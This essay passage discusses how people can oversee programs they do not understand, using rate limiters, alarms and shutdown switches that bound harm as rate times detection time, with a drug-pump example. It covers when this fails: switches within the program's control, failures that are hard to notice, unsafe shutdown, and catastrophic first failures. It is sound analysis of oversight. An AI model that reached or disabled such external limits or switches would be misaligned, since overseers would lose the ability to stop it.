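People who oversee a program want to limit the harm it can do, notice when it fails, and be able to stop it. They can often do all this without understanding the program, much as they rely on software they have never proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues observed in 2016 that everyone uses smartphones without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubted that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

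Limits, alarms and switches work best together. Suppose a program controls a drug pump, a valve limits the flow to 10 ml an hour, and an alarm and cut-off stop the pump within six minutes of a fault. The patient then gets at most 1 ml of the drug in error, whatever the program does. In general, if a limiter keeps the rate of harm below r and people notice and stop it within time t, the total harm is at most r × t. Overseers can calculate this limit without knowing how the program works.

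However, the calculation depends on conditions that people have to check. The valve and the switch must be out of the program's control. Someone must be able to recognize a failure, which is easy for an overdose but hard for advice that is slightly wrong in thousands of cases. Stopping the program must also be safe, which it isn't if the patient depends on the drug from minute to minute. For Cook's reactor, the harm from one failure might come so fast that no realistic t is short enough.

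Wolfram compares a world run by AIs to the weather, which people can't control and can only partly predict. He suggests building civilisation so that the surprises "don't fundamentally matter". This amounts to keeping r × t small. The approach suits systems whose failures do limited damage, but he offers no way to apply it to a system whose first failure could be catastrophic.

People can't reliably predict how a program will behave on inputs unlike those they have tested unless they understand the program or have a proof about it. Gao's team predicted their network's mistakes on long nested lists because they had worked out how its bracket circuit worked. People who don't understand a program also have trouble repairing it. They can return to an older version or run the search again with the failed case added to the tests, but the new program may fail somewhere else.
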